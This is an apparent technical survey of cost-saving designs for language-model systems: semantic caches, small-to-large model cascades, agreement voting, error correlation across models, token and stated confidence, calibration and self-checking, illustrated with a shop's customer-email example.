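A semantic cache uses similarity to avoid calling any model. It stores past requests with their answers. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar stored request and returns that request's answer if the similarity score is above a cut-off. The cache doesn't compare the answers themselves. Xin and Abouelseoud point out that "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" score as very similar but need different answers.

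They ran 60,000 chatbot requests, many of them paraphrases of each other, and 150,000 search queries through such a cache.

| Requests | Cut-off | Answered from cache | Wrong, as share of all requests | Wrong, as share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
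| Search | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

The error rates at high cut-offs are too high, because the test sets count an answer as wrong whenever the two questions have different group labels, even though some of these questions differ only in word order. From a sample checked by hand, the researchers estimate that 82% of the chatbot errors and 88% of the search errors at similarities of 0.97 and above were reusable answers. That would reduce the errors at a cut-off of 0.97 to roughly 0.9% and 0.6% of requests. The labels are more reliable at lower similarities, and a similar correction at 0.80 leaves error rates of roughly 7% and 22%. These corrections are rough, because they rest on one person's reading of about 250 examples, but a cut-off of 0.80 still looks unsafe on both sets.

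Other tests show the same trade-off. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a cut-off of 0.70, about 90% of the cached answers were appropriate. At 0.97, 97% were, but the cache found only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model review the answers that their 0.55 cut-off let through on two sets, and it judged only 2% to 4% of them reusable. Even among the closest tenth of the chatbot pairs, it approved only 9%. Many of those requests used the same long template with different content, so their embeddings were almost identical. The exact percentages are doubtful because the judge was a small model that saw only the questions. The template problem, however, would affect any company whose software wraps requests in standard instructions.

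Testing on isolated pairs also misses errors that arise when a cache picks the best match from many stored requests, which gives wrong matches many chances to score highly. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) tests nine embedding models and ten rerankers, which read a request together with each stored candidate and score the pair again. One reranker scored 0.748 on the standard ranking test but only 0.171 on a measure based on the answers a cache would actually return, where a perfect system would score 0.809. With 50 candidates per request, none of the rerankers improved on the best embedding model alone, which scored 0.445.

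Xin and Abouelseoud checked only the uncertain matches, scoring between 0.80 and 0.97, with a small model that reads the new request and the stored answer. A perfect checker would let the cache answer 21 percentage points more of the chatbot requests and 28 points more of the search queries with no more errors. An off-the-shelf checker gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chatbot requests but did worse than raising the cut-off on search queries. Training the checker on examples from the same traffic raised the best gains to 6.9 points on chatbot requests and 2.3 points on search queries. But training made the checker worse on Comcast's support tweets, where the share of reusable answers had risen from 1% in the training period to 5% later. Each check took about 33 milliseconds. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that using a language model as the checker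 would add a call to many requests and lose much of the time saved.

A cache also repeats the mistakes of the model that filled it. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache that learns its cut-offs and guarantees a maximum error rate. The guarantee limits how often a stored answer differs from the model's current answer, but doesn't cover whether either is correct. In that test, 62% to 92% of the cached answers were wrong because the model was right 8% to 38% of the time.

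### Which measure suits which output

Exact match after normalisation is enough to compare labels from a fixed list, such as "refund" or "store credit". Extracted data needs the same test on each field, after converting dates and amounts to one format. Comparing whole records as text would hide a wrong digit among many correct ones.

Two code outputs should be compared by running both against the same tests. Tool calls should be compared by function name and arguments, or by final state when several valid sequences of calls lead to it.

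Free text is hard to compare. Overlap and embedding scores are weak evidence of whether two replies agree, so a score should not decide the matter alone. The best available option is a language-model judge that is given the question and the source documents, follows written criteria and has had some of its verdicts checked by people. The shop can simplify the judge's task by first extracting the facts that matter from each reply, which for the lamp email are the decision (refund, store credit or neither) and the deadline. Software can compare those facts exactly, which catches both the wrong figure and the "cannot", and leave only the rest of the reply to the judge.

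## Using agreement between outputs to accept the small model's answer

Most cascades that rely on agreement compare cheap outputs with each other. They draw several answers from the small model, or one from each of several small models, then accept the answer if the outputs agree and escalate to the large model if they don't. Comparing the small model's answer with the large model's works on a test sample, but for a live request it would mean paying for the large model's answer, which might as well be used.

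### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is useful only if wrong answers match less often than right ones. Suppose the small model is right on 780 of 1,000 requests, as in the earlier sample, and the software draws a second answer to each. The second answer matches the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If the cascade keeps only the answers that match, it keeps 702 right answers and 77 wrong ones, so 90% of the kept answers are right. If wrong answers match 80% of the time instead, it keeps 176 wrong ones, and 80% of the kept answers are right.

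| How often a wrong answer repeats | Answers kept | Right among those kept | Right after escalating the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 779 | 90% | 87.3% |
| 80% | 878 | 80% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 922 | 76% | 77.5% |

The last column is based on the large model's results on the same sample and on the assumption that it is equally likely to correct a mistake whether or not the small model's answers matched. The small model alone gets 78% and the large model alone 88%. In the bottom row, the check does more harm than good because it escalates only requests that the small model had already got right.

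The odds that a kept answer is right are the small model's usual odds, 780 to 220, multiplied by the match rate for right answers and divided by the match rate for wrong ones. If right answers matched every time, the 90% in the top row would rise only to 91%. Cutting the match rate for wrong answers from 35% to 20% would instead raise it to 94%. A good agreement check therefore depends mostly on making wrong answers differ from one output to the next.

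Mistakes vary more when there are many ways to be wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, use this to set a threshold for agreement. Suppose no single wrong answer takes more than half of the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than half of a large number of samples, so an answer that does must be right. If the most common mistake takes up to three quarters of that probability, the threshold rises to three quarters. If the model always makes the same mistake, even unanimous samples don't show that the answer is right.

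They measured this on three chart-reading models, using the questions where the most common answer was wrong. At the median, a single wrong answer accounted for about 67% to 75% of the total probability of all wrong answers, so half of these questions would need an even higher threshold. Calculating the threshold requires knowing the right answer, so a team can't do it for a live request, but it can estimate the threshold from graded requests.

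### Asking one model several times

*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early cascade of this kind. GPT-3.5-turbo answered each question 20 times, and the cascade kept the most common answer if its share of the samples reached a threshold; otherwise, GPT-4 answered. On six sets of reasoning questions, the best versions averaged about 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4, at 40% of the cost. The cost comparison assumes GPT-4 answered every question three times and took the majority answer, so the saving over a single GPT-4 answer would be smaller.

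The best versions asked for some answers as reasoning in prose and others as short programs. When the researchers changed only the worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo often repeated its mistake, but when it had to write a program, it tended to make a different one. Khanbayov and Kurban found something similar with charts. On all three models, drawing the same data in eight styles and asking about each picture gave a better signal than asking eight times about one picture. A shop could try this with its mail by using one prompt to ask for the refund deadline and another to ask how many days the customer has left.

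*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the signal on a larger scale, using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from the GPT-4.1 family. Each model answered each question 50 times. The table shows the results on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong on those questions |
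|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Agreement helped with mini but was almost useless with GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, which repeated its wrong answers nearly as consistently as its right ones. Ding saw the same pattern in a smaller test of Claude models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% and the larger Opus 4.7 on 36%.

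Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, mini's most common answer stayed the same across orders on only 35% of questions. A few questions also seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct. The error rates therefore don't carry over to customer mail, and newer models would make fewer mistakes on GPQA. But the results are good evidence that a high agreement rate means different things for different models.

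Ding also simulated a cascade that started with nano and escalated when agreement was low. At best it got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% when mini answered all of them. The cascade sent its hard questions to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate on them than mini, and a better acceptance check can't correct for that.

The errors that repeated sampling misses don't seem to disappear as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as "self-consistent" if 15 extra samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones. So as small models improve, repeated sampling may miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

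Tan and colleagues also tested a score based on how many different meanings appear among the samples. They measured how often the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 82% to 92% of the time when the wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent.

A second model may catch some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure is slightly optimistic for a cascade, which would usually draw only one answer from the second model, and that answer could match the mistake by chance. Llama3.1-70B is also much larger than the models people would want to use for this check.

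### Several small models voting

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which several small models answer each request. The system calculates the fraction of them that gave the most common answer and keeps that answer if the fraction is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the request to a larger model, or to a group of larger models that vote in the same way. The method needs no training beyond choosing the threshold on a small set of graded requests.

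The researchers call an escalation rule safe if the chance that a request is both kept and answered wrongly is at most some small number, ε. This chance is measured over all requests, not just the kept ones. In the first row of the shop's example, it is 77 out of 1,000, or 7.7%. A cascade with a safe rule has an error rate at most ε higher than that of the large model alone. This is because the cascade is wrong only when it keeps a wrong answer, which happens at most ε of the time, or when it escalates and the large model is wrong, which can't happen more often than the large model is wrong overall.

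The guarantee is useful but loose. In the example, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is 80.3%, while the estimate in the table is 87.3%. The guarantee counts every wrong answer that the cascade keeps as a loss, although the large model would have got some of those requests wrong too. It also leaves out the requests that only the small model gets right.

A safe rule may not exist. If all the models agree on a wrong answer for 5% of requests, even the strictest vote, which requires them all to agree, accepts those answers, so no threshold can bring ε below 5%.

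In one experiment, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters voted first, at $0.10 to $0.30 per million tokens. If they disagreed, three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters voted. If those also disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B answered, at $5 per million tokens. The system matched the accuracy of three cascades with more complicated designs, including FrugalGPT and one by Yue and colleagues, at an average price 2 to 25 times lower. The models and prices are from 2024, and the result depends heavily on the small models being very cheap.

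*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) are right when they all agree. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four agreed on 85% of questions, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

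The two lower figures are hard to trust. Liu's panel got only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right when it took the most common answer, yet Chen measured Sonnet 4.6 alone at 85% on a sample from the same test in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). A problem in Liu's set-up, such as cut-off answers or answers misread by the grading software, probably lowered the scores and could also have affected how often the models agreed. The mathematics result does not have this problem.

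Liu also tried an arrangement in which two models answer first and the other two answer only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, it matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per question instead of 4. On the hardest tests, the first two models disagreed on 60% to 70% of questions, so it saved far fewer answers.

### Agreement in meaning for free text

Voting works only when software can match answers exactly, which rules out most customer mail. Soiffer and colleagues replace the vote with a similarity score. Several small models each write a reply, and the software computes each reply's average similarity to the others. The system sends the reply with the highest average if that average is above a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the message to the larger model.

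Suppose three small models answer the lamp email. Replies A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4. The average similarity is 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.45 for C. The shop sends A because its average is the highest and exceeds the threshold of 0.6. The averages therefore determine both whether to escalate and which reply is most typical.

Soiffer and colleagues tested the rule with small models of up to 8 billion parameters and Llama3.1-70B as the large model. The table shows each system's quality at 40% of the computation the large model would need. The comparison cascade used token confidence, the probabilities that a small model assigns to its own words.

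| Task | Agreement cascade | Token-confidence cascade | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia questions without a passage (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The figures for the two question sets measure how often the answers are right. They can't be compared with the other two figures, which measure how closely the text resembles a human reference.

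On summaries and translation, the agreement cascade did only slightly better than escalating at random. Averaged over all escalation rates, it scored 0.264 against 0.258 on summaries and 0.747 against 0.744 on translation. The small models were already nearly as good as the large one by these measures, so it hardly mattered which requests the cascade escalated. Agreement made more difference on SQuAD, where it scored 0.835 against 0.805. The table also shows the best configuration of each kind, but the researchers seem to have chosen it on the same test data, so a lead of 0.002 or 0.003 is close to meaningless.

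On TriviaQA, where answers are one to three tokens long, agreement was still much better than random escalation but worse than token confidence. Only one of the three small models was reasonably good at the task, and when the two weaker models gave different answers from it, that mostly reflected their own lack of knowledge. A weak model can still be useful, though. On translation, disagreements between a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and one a third of its size were a better guide to escalation than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own confidence.

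This method has the same weaknesses as similarity scores, so the shop would do better to compare the decision and the deadline extracted from each reply.

Liu applied the same idea to programs by having several models each write one for the same task, then comparing how the programs behaved on the same inputs. Programs passed separate tests 95.2% of the time when they all behaved the same way, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

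### Designs in which the large model always runs

A short answer from the large model costs much less than a full reply. With GPT-6.2 Astra, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 1,000 costs 4.8 cents, while reading 1,000 and writing only ten costs 0.84 cents. A short answer from the large model can therefore be an affordable check on a long answer from the small model, as long as the large model doesn't reason at length first.

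In *Rethinking Model Efficiency*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system on this idea using the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text.

1. Both models answer briefly, without reasoning. If the answers match, the system returns that answer.
2. If they differ, the small model reasons at length and answers again. The system returns the new answer if it matches the large model's short one.
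3. If they still differ, the large model reads the small model's reasoning and gives a final short answer.

Across six tests, 55% to 95% of questions ended at the first step and 5% to 29% reached the third. The system scored 0.1 to 6.4 points higher than the large model's short answers on all six tests. When the large model did its own reasoning, it scored up to 3.8 points higher than the system on five of the six. On a set of questions about charts, the system was 2.4 times as fast as the reasoning large model and slightly more accurate.

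The large model answers every question here, so this is not a cascade in the usual sense. The method saves money by having the large model generate less text. The saving would be small for a service that sends long documents with every request, since processing them would make up most of the bill.

Passing the small model's work to the large one doesn't always help. Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4 the small model's two conflicting answers as hints, which improved the results slightly on one test and made them much worse on two others. Dong and colleagues instead passed the small model's whole line of reasoning to a large model that would not otherwise have reasoned.

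Speculative decoding also pairs a small model with a large one, but its purpose is to speed up the large model's own output. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which can be faster than writing them one at a time. Suppose the small model gives the next word a 50% chance of being "credit" and a 50% chance of being "refund", while the large model's chances are 40% and 60%. The software always accepts a drafted "refund", but it accepts a drafted "credit" only 80% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "refund". "Credit" then appears 40% of the time and "refund" 60%, exactly as if the large model had written the text alone. There is therefore no need to check whether the small model's answer is good enough, but the large model still has to process every token. The speed-up isn't guaranteed. When Dong and colleagues tried it with their two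 models, the large one accepted 60% of the drafted tokens, and the pair was 16% slower than the large model alone in their software.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same ones. On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models and uses questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covers 349 models and mostly uses questions with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised the match rate by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, so picking models from different companies removes only a small part of the problem.

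Ding found a similar pattern in smaller 2026 tests, which compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 questions, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Random matching would have produced the same wrong option 27% to 38% of the time. The samples are tiny, and the Opus result could be chance.

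These rates can be used directly in the agreement calculation. If a second small model fails on 60% of the requests that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 36% of the first model's mistakes, close to the 35% in the shop's first example. How often wrong answers match depends heavily on the form of the answer. If the models only have to choose between "refund", "store credit" and "neither", there are just two ways to be wrong, and two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will match half the time. Asking for the deadline and the amount as well allows more possible wrong answers, so mistakes are less likely to match.

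Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the hardest case, true-or-false questions, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. They tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

They also use a formula that separates accuracy from similarity. If two models are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 22% and ρ = 0.36, both are wrong about 11.0% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 9.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate to 11% reduces it to 4.7%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They measured these with classifiers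 trained on the models' internal signals, so the figures for written answers may differ. Still, a more accurate pair of models looks like a better choice here than a more varied one.

The same paper describes a way to find some shared mistakes without any grading. The software gives each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models do this, they share an error. The check misses models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

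Voting can also do worse than the best single model when the models differ in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

Chen measured the opposite quantity, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers can't be right on those questions. Among 67 models, the share was 5.2% on MATH-500, or 17 of 330 questions. The true share is probably lower, because Chen's grading software required answers to match in a fixed form. Liu's software accepted mathematically equivalent answers, and on 98.6% of the same test's questions, it graded at least one of twelve answers from Qwen3-235B alone as right. Chen also found, more robustly, that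 the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together.

Errors can also be similar without being identical. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster err in the same direction. The correlation is still a reason not to treat three similar forecasts as independent.

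### Measuring the match rates on real requests

The shop can measure agreement itself rather than rely on these figures. It can get a second answer for each of its 1,000 graded emails, from the same small model or another one, and count how often the two answers match when the first is right and when it is wrong.

The repeat rate for wrong answers is less certain than the rate for right ones because there are only 220 wrong answers. If 35% of them repeat, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 41%, and the share of kept answers that are right could be from 89% to 92%. With only 100 graded emails, there would be about 22 wrong answers, the interval would run from 15% to 55%, and the share of kept answers that are right could be from 85% to 96%. A shop with few graded emails would gain more from finding and grading more of the small model's mistakes than from drawing more samples for each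 email.

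## Accepting an answer by confidence, a trained grader, self-checking or tests

A cascade can also judge a single answer from the small model, without generating others to compare it with. Some systems train a separate grader for this. Others use the small model's confidence, ask it to check its work, or run a test on the output.

### FrugalGPT and its trained grader

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade from 12 commercial models offered by five companies. It sends a request to a short list of models in turn and stops at the first answer whose score reaches that model's threshold. Someone has to choose the models, their order and the thresholds. The researchers treated this as one problem, which is to get the most right answers while keeping the average cost within a budget b:

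maximise E[r(a, f_z(q))] while E[c₁(q) + … + c_z(q)] ≤ b

Here q is a request, a is its correct answer, and E is the average over requests. The i-th model on the list gives the answer fᵢ(q) at a cost of cᵢ(q). The reward r measures how good an answer is, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A grader g scores each answer, and z is the position of the first model whose score g(q, fᵢ(q)) reaches the threshold τᵢ. The cost is a sum because a request that reaches the third model has already been run on the first two.

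Trying every list with every set of thresholds would take too long, so the researchers used lists of three models, skipped those whose models rarely disagreed, and estimated the results of most settings from a few samples.

The grader was DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of the twelve. The researchers trained it on graded examples to take a request and an answer and predict whether the answer was right. Running it costs almost nothing compared with another call to a commercial model.

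One test used HEADLINES, a set of 10,000 news headlines about gold. The task is to classify each headline by whether it means the price is going up, going down, staying neutral or none of these. With a budget of a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the system learned to call GPT-J first and keep its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-L and kept that answer if the score was above 0.37, and it sent the rest to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. Higher accuracy was possible because, on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right.

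The better-known figures come from a different comparison, in which the researchers looked for the cheapest cascade that matched the best single model's accuracy.

| Task | Best single model | Saving at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HEADLINES: which way the gold price is going | GPT-4 | 98.3% |
| OVERRULING: whether a sentence overrules an earlier legal case | GPT-4 | 73.3% |
| COQA: questions about a passage | GPT-3 | 59.2% |

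Since the cascade saved 98.3% of GPT-4's cost, GPT-4 must have answered fewer than 2 in 100 headlines. The task suited the cheap models because each prompt contained eight worked examples and the answer was a single label. Almost all of the cost was therefore for input, which was 150 times as expensive with GPT-4 as with GPT-J. With a price ratio of 4, like OpenAI's in late 2026, a cascade that never escalated would save only 75%.

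The grader probably also benefited from having only four possible answers. A model that can tell whether "down" is the right label for a headline has nearly learned the task itself, because it can try all four labels and pick the best. Judging whether a free-text reply to a customer is right is much harder for a model the size of DistilBERT.

The grader also needs labelled examples that resemble the live requests. If the shop changed its return period from 60 days to 45, a grader trained on last year's mail would keep approving the old answer. It can waste money even on familiar requests. In one COQA example, all three models gave the same answer, but the system paid for all three because the grader scored the first two too low to accept.

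### Token probabilities

Token confidence combines the probabilities a model gives to its own words into one score. Three common methods are multiplying the probabilities (equivalent to summing their logarithms), averaging their logarithms, and taking a quantile, such as the lowest probability.

Suppose the shop has three draft replies. Two contain a questionable word, such as "refund" where the policy allows only store credit, and the third is correct.

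| Reply | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens: one at 0.40, the rest at 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.918 | 0.40 |
| 60 tokens: one at 0.40, the rest at 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.975 | 0.40 |
| 60 tokens: all at 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.970 | 0.97 |

The sound reply has the lowest product because it is long and none of its token probabilities are very high. Its average is also lower than that of the long reply with the shaky word, because that reply's 59 easy tokens outweigh the doubtful one. Ranking by the lowest token probability gets this case right, but it would also reject a good reply in which the model split its probability between "gladly" and "happily".

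Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, tested these rules on 17 tasks with two of Google's FLAN-T5 models. On trivia questions, the sum did 13% worse than escalating at random, while the average did 4% better. On questions in Swahili, the sum did 10% better than random and the average 5% worse. No single quantile worked on every task either. The researchers then trained a small predictor on several quantiles to spot requests that only the large model gets right, and it beat random escalation on 16 of the 17 tasks. By contrast, *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared six rules on a small model trained for use in a cascade, and the plain average worked best for both classification and translation. The best rule seems to depend on the model and the task.

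Newer results are mixed but mostly favourable. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight checks on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability of the tokens, was consistently among the best three.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) measured confidence by the gap between the two likeliest tokens at each position, averaged over the whole output. The task was to extract camera settings and equipment from 75,000 search queries in a photo-management program. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.847 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented items, and one with 12 billion scored 0.932. The cascade reached 0.91 at a reported 31% less than the large model's cost. That saving is overstated because the calculation omits the cost of running the small model on escalated queries. The reported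 costs imply that about 53% of queries were escalated, and including the small model's cost for them cuts the saving to about 13%.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that token probabilities are useless for models with under 3 billion parameters, which gave nearly every token a probability above 0.999 whether or not the answer was right. The measurement is doubtful. In one example, a model apparently assigned nearly all the probability to D, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. With that probability, the other letters would almost never appear. Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions.

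The more common obstacle is getting access to token probabilities. Anthropic does not give them to customers, and OpenAI gives them only when the model's reasoning is switched off.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The software can also ask the small model to rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that its answer is right. This works with any provider and adds only a few tokens.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tried this at the education organisation Khan Academy. Models read students' conversations with a chatbot about mathematics and decided whether the student had shown understanding of a particular point. Three experts had graded each of the 2,100 decisions. The table gives agreement with the experts' majority as kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. The second column shows how often the small model's confidence ranked a right decision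 above a wrong one.

| Small and large model | Right ranked above wrong | Escalated | Kappa: small, cascade, large | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 86% | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 68% | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 81% |

The Claude cascade recovered about half of the gap between Haiku and Opus, but that gap was small, and Haiku alone would have saved 83%. The 95% interval for the cascade's difference from Opus runs from 0.039 worse to 0.005 better, so a real loss is quite possible.

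Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, nearly all of them close to 100. Its cascade recovered a respectable 60% or so of the gap, but the only way to get more accuracy was to escalate every query. It helps to check the spread of a model's confidence scores before planning a cascade around them.

In tests by Chuang and colleagues, stated confidence matched correctness poorly across models and tasks. Their models were older and much less capable than Haiku 4.5, which may explain why Haiku's scores did better. But on the hardest cases, the 10% of decisions where the experts disagreed with each other, Haiku's scores ranked a correct decision above an incorrect one only 62% of the time.

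### Calibration and how to repair it

A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the shop's small model gives 600 of its 1,000 replies a confidence of 0.98 and the other 400 a confidence of 0.90. If 528 replies in the first group are right (88%) and 252 in the second (63%), the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 27 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.168.

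The simplest correction is to replace each group's confidence with its measured accuracy, so that 0.98 becomes 0.88 and 0.90 becomes 0.63. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve, replacing a score s with 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)) and fitting a and b to a set of graded answers. Temperature scaling, in its simplest form, adjusts only a. If s is measured as log-odds, this can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't correct a model whose answers at 0.9 confidence are right 40% of the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies b as the term that makes it possible to calibrate overconfident small models. Isotonic regression, which Kotte used, fits a series of steps that never go down.

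A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which replies to escalate. If the shop gave every reply a score of 0.78, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish one reply from another. Repair doesn't help with this, because all of these methods normally leave the replies in the same order. Accepting replies above 0.95 on the raw scale selects the same 600 as accepting those above 0.80 on the repaired one. Kotte's repair cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, but it can't have made the signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One rival method in that test used the same signal without the repair and cost only 5% more, and the difference must come from how each method chose its threshold.

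Calibration does help when a system compares the confidence of two different models. Suppose the large model reports a confidence of 1.00 on the shop's first group and is right 90% of the time, and reports 0.92 on the second and is right 85% of the time. Its raw confidence is 0.02 higher than the small model's in both groups, so escalating either group seems equally worthwhile. After both models are calibrated, the lead is 0.02 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, so the shop should clearly escalate the second.

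Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, built a cascade on this comparison, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran both models on a validation set, split the questions into equal-sized groups by the small model's confidence, and calculated the large model's average lead in each group. For a new question, the small model runs first, and the system keeps its answer if its confidence falls in a group where the large model's lead was small.

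The researchers tested the repaired scores on five sets of questions covering programming, arithmetic, science and general knowledge. The repaired scores led to higher accuracy than the raw ones on all five, at every share of questions left to the small model. Averaged over all budgets, the cascade with repaired scores recovered 70% of the accuracy gap between the two models on general knowledge, 69% on short Python programs and 75% on school arithmetic. Escalating at random would recover 50%. The choice of repair method made little difference.

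This is decent evidence that repairing confidence improves routing in a system that compares two models. However, all five sets have checkable answers, and the researchers say that confidence for open-ended text remains an unsolved problem. The repair was also incomplete, as the small model's calibration error on the general-knowledge questions fell only from 0.18 to 0.09. A team that has graded answers from both models could skip the confidence step for the large model and use the measured difference in accuracy in each group.

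### Asking the model to check its answer

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has the small model check its own answer against the source text. Given the passage, the question, its answer and four worked examples of checking, the model labels the answer correct or incorrect. AutoMix repeats this check several times with some randomness and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the score. In one example, Llama 2 answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, then rejected that answer when it checked the passage, which gives the date as about 2737 B.C.

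The simple version keeps the small model's answers that score above a threshold. The other version uses the score as weak evidence of how well each model would do on the question, which can't be observed directly. It learns which scores tend to go with which outcomes from as few as 50 graded examples, then picks the action with the best expected accuracy minus cost. It can therefore keep the small model's answer even when the score is very low, if the large model usually fails such questions too, because calling the large model would add cost with little chance of a rescue.

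The researchers compared the cascade's accuracy gain per extra dollar with the gain per extra dollar from sending everything to GPT-4. If using GPT-4 throughout adds one point of accuracy per extra dollar, a result of +50% means that the cascade adds 1.5. Across three small models and five sets of questions about documents or dialogues, the second version's results ranged from +8.5% to +157%. The simple threshold did nearly as well in most cases. FrugalGPT's grader did worse than the second version in 14 of the 15 combinations.

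These gains are based on GPT-4 costing 60 to 200 times as much as the small model. The check costs about as much as a second small-model answer, because the model reads the passage again. At a price ratio of 80, an answer and a check together cost 2.5% of a large-model answer. At a ratio of 4, they cost 50%, before any escalation to the large model. The researchers designed the method for questions with a text to check against, and they exclude factual questions without one. The method suits the lamp email because the return policy comes with it.

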